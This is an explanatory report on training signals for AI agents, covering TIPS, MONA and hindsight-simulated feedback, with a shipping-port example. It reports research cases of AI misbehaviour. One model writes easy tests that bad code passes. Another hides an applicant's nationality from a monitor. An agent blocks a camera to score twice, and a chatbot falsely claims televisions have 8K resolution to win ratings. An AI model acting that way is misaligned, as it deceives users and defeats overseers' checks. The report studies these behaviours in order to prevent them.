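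With only a few completions, though, luck affects the label. Suppose a simulator completes eight shipments through each of two ports, with different weather each time, and the true chances of arriving on time are 90 and 70 per cent. The worse port will do better in 8 per cent of such comparisons and equally well in another 15 per cent. More completions make the estimates more accurate, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes. But under the rule that one success is enough, both ports would still pass almost every time, so the developer has to keep the success rate itself as the label.

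### Learning to judge steps from results alone

In the 2022 experiment, a reward model trained on final answers learned to judge steps as a by-product. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, TIPS, that produces this effect deliberately. A language model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels every step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction about the final answer, but a model that checks the steps carefully is more likely to get that prediction right.

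Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first mistake from 60.3 to 85.2. On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5. The smaller model scored higher partly because it started from a newer and better model. When both methods used the same starting model, TIPS scored 77.7 with 3,200 examples, while an older way of deriving step scores from outcomes scored 41.5 with 197,000.

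The gains were much smaller for agents that use tools and talk to customers. On four sets of such tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model identified the first error in 43.7 per cent of cases before training and 49.1 per cent after. A larger model did slightly worse on one of the four sets after training.

The paper's theory suggests one reason. The amount of information about the steps in the model's thoughts is at least

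uncertainty about the result − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty that remains when the quality of every step is known

The last term is close to what this report calls luck. In mathematics it is nearly zero, because if every step is valid, the answer is almost certainly right.

Suppose half of all shipping runs contain a bad decision, and 90 per cent of sound runs succeed but only 10 per cent of flawed ones do. The result then has 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. Even a perfect judge of decisions will predict the result wrongly 10 per cent of the time, which takes away 0.47 bits, and luck takes away another 0.47. The formula then guarantees only 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit if there were no luck. With success rates of 80 and 20 per cent, it would guarantee nothing. The model might still learn to judge decisions, since the formula gives only a minimum, but a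 developer couldn't rely on that.

### Approving a step before its result is known

Developers could avoid luck by scoring each step before its consequences are known. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. In MONA, the signal for an action is

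immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward affects the action's score, so training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead. For example, a shipping overseer could score the second port 0.9 and the usual port 0.7. If a storm then closed the second port, its score would still be 0.9.

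Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a different purpose, to stop agents from learning plans that earn high scores by undermining the scoring. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks.

In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. The score for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests.

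In one task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training found ways to convey nationality that a monitor didn't notice. The model trained with MONA did not, and it made about the best decisions possible without that information.

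The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9 per cent.

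Both training methods used the same scores for each step in the programming and loan tasks, so scoring the steps was not enough to prevent the problem. This is because ordinary training passes credit for later steps back to earlier ones. If a developer scores the choice of port fairly but then adds the score for arrival, the storm affects the training signal again. Scoring a model's reasoning can also teach it to make the reasoning look good, and *VeriGate* advises against relying on step scores as the main reward.

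### What foresight costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught that move. The method also doesn't address misconduct that takes only one step, such as flattering a user. For these reasons, they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

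How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it loses none if the overseer knows the true value of every action, assuming that training finds the best possible agent. If the overseer instead values each action by how well a particular expert would do afterwards, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. A real overseer makes mistakes, and the agent learns to do whatever the overseer expects to work, just as politicians pander by doing what voters expect to work.

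Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of games, and an agent that rarely completes anything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval fails, but there is no evidence yet that it works well.

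Basing the approval on simulated results can still reward manipulation. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each rewritten application, and used the resulting loan decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the text, and nationality again affected the decisions. So averaging over many completions can remove luck and still leave the agent free to manipulate whoever completes the task. Simulation is safer when it covers events that the agent's words can't change, such as the weather.

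### Raters who have to guess the consequences

MONA depends on raters' foresight, but raters can be bad at predicting consequences, and an AI can mislead them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) therefore argue that raters should see the consequences before they rate. When people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they score how well they expect things to turn out. Training on those ratings rewards the AI for raising expectations, whether or not its advice is good.

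The main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the details of three products. The customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products have it. In one case, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the feature when neither did. In simulations, customers' satisfaction rose as training went on, while the real value of their purchases fell.

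In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet the customer's needs. The rater sees this simulation before scoring the chatbot. To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues used a language model as the rater instead of people.

In the test that followed, 200 people each talked to one of the two finished chatbots. They rated it immediately after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

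| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so people couldn't tell the good adviser from the bad one when the conversation ended. The later differences are far too large to be due to chance among these participants. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios and chatbot answers prepared in advance, so the effect could be larger or smaller in free conversation.

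The result in this experiment wasn't due to luck, which is why the findings only seem to contradict the advice to hide results from raters. The television already lacked 8K resolution when the chatbot recommended it, and the chatbot had that information. The result therefore gave the customer new information about the chatbot's honesty, so by Holmström's informativeness principle it should count towards the score. If a courier had dropped a suitable television, the result would have given no information about the quality of the advice. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether people would mark the chatbot down for such an accident.

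A rater could also have caught the false claim by reading the product details the chatbot had. The rater would then have the relevant information without seeing a result that luck could affect. The human study didn't include this simpler remedy, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from hindsight and how much from facts the raters had lacked.

In response to this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, a one-step form of misconduct, but argue that it can bring back the multi-step schemes that MONA prevents, as simulated results did in the loan task. For future systems much more capable than people, they prefer to keep feedback based on foresight and find other ways to help raters spot one-step misconduct.

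Liang and colleagues' partial answer is that the chatbot can't distort the simulated facts if the model that simulates them doesn't read the conversation. But the simulated customer has to read it to choose a product, so a persuasive chatbot could still influence that choice, much as the agent in the loan task influenced the model that made the final decision. The customer would at least discover a false claim about the product before giving a rating.

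The two approaches are easier to combine for a decision like the choice of port. A developer could simulate many weeks of weather without using anything the agent had written, and show raters the average result for each port. But any error in the simulator would affect all the raters. If it simulated too few storms at the second port, for example, they would all overrate that port.
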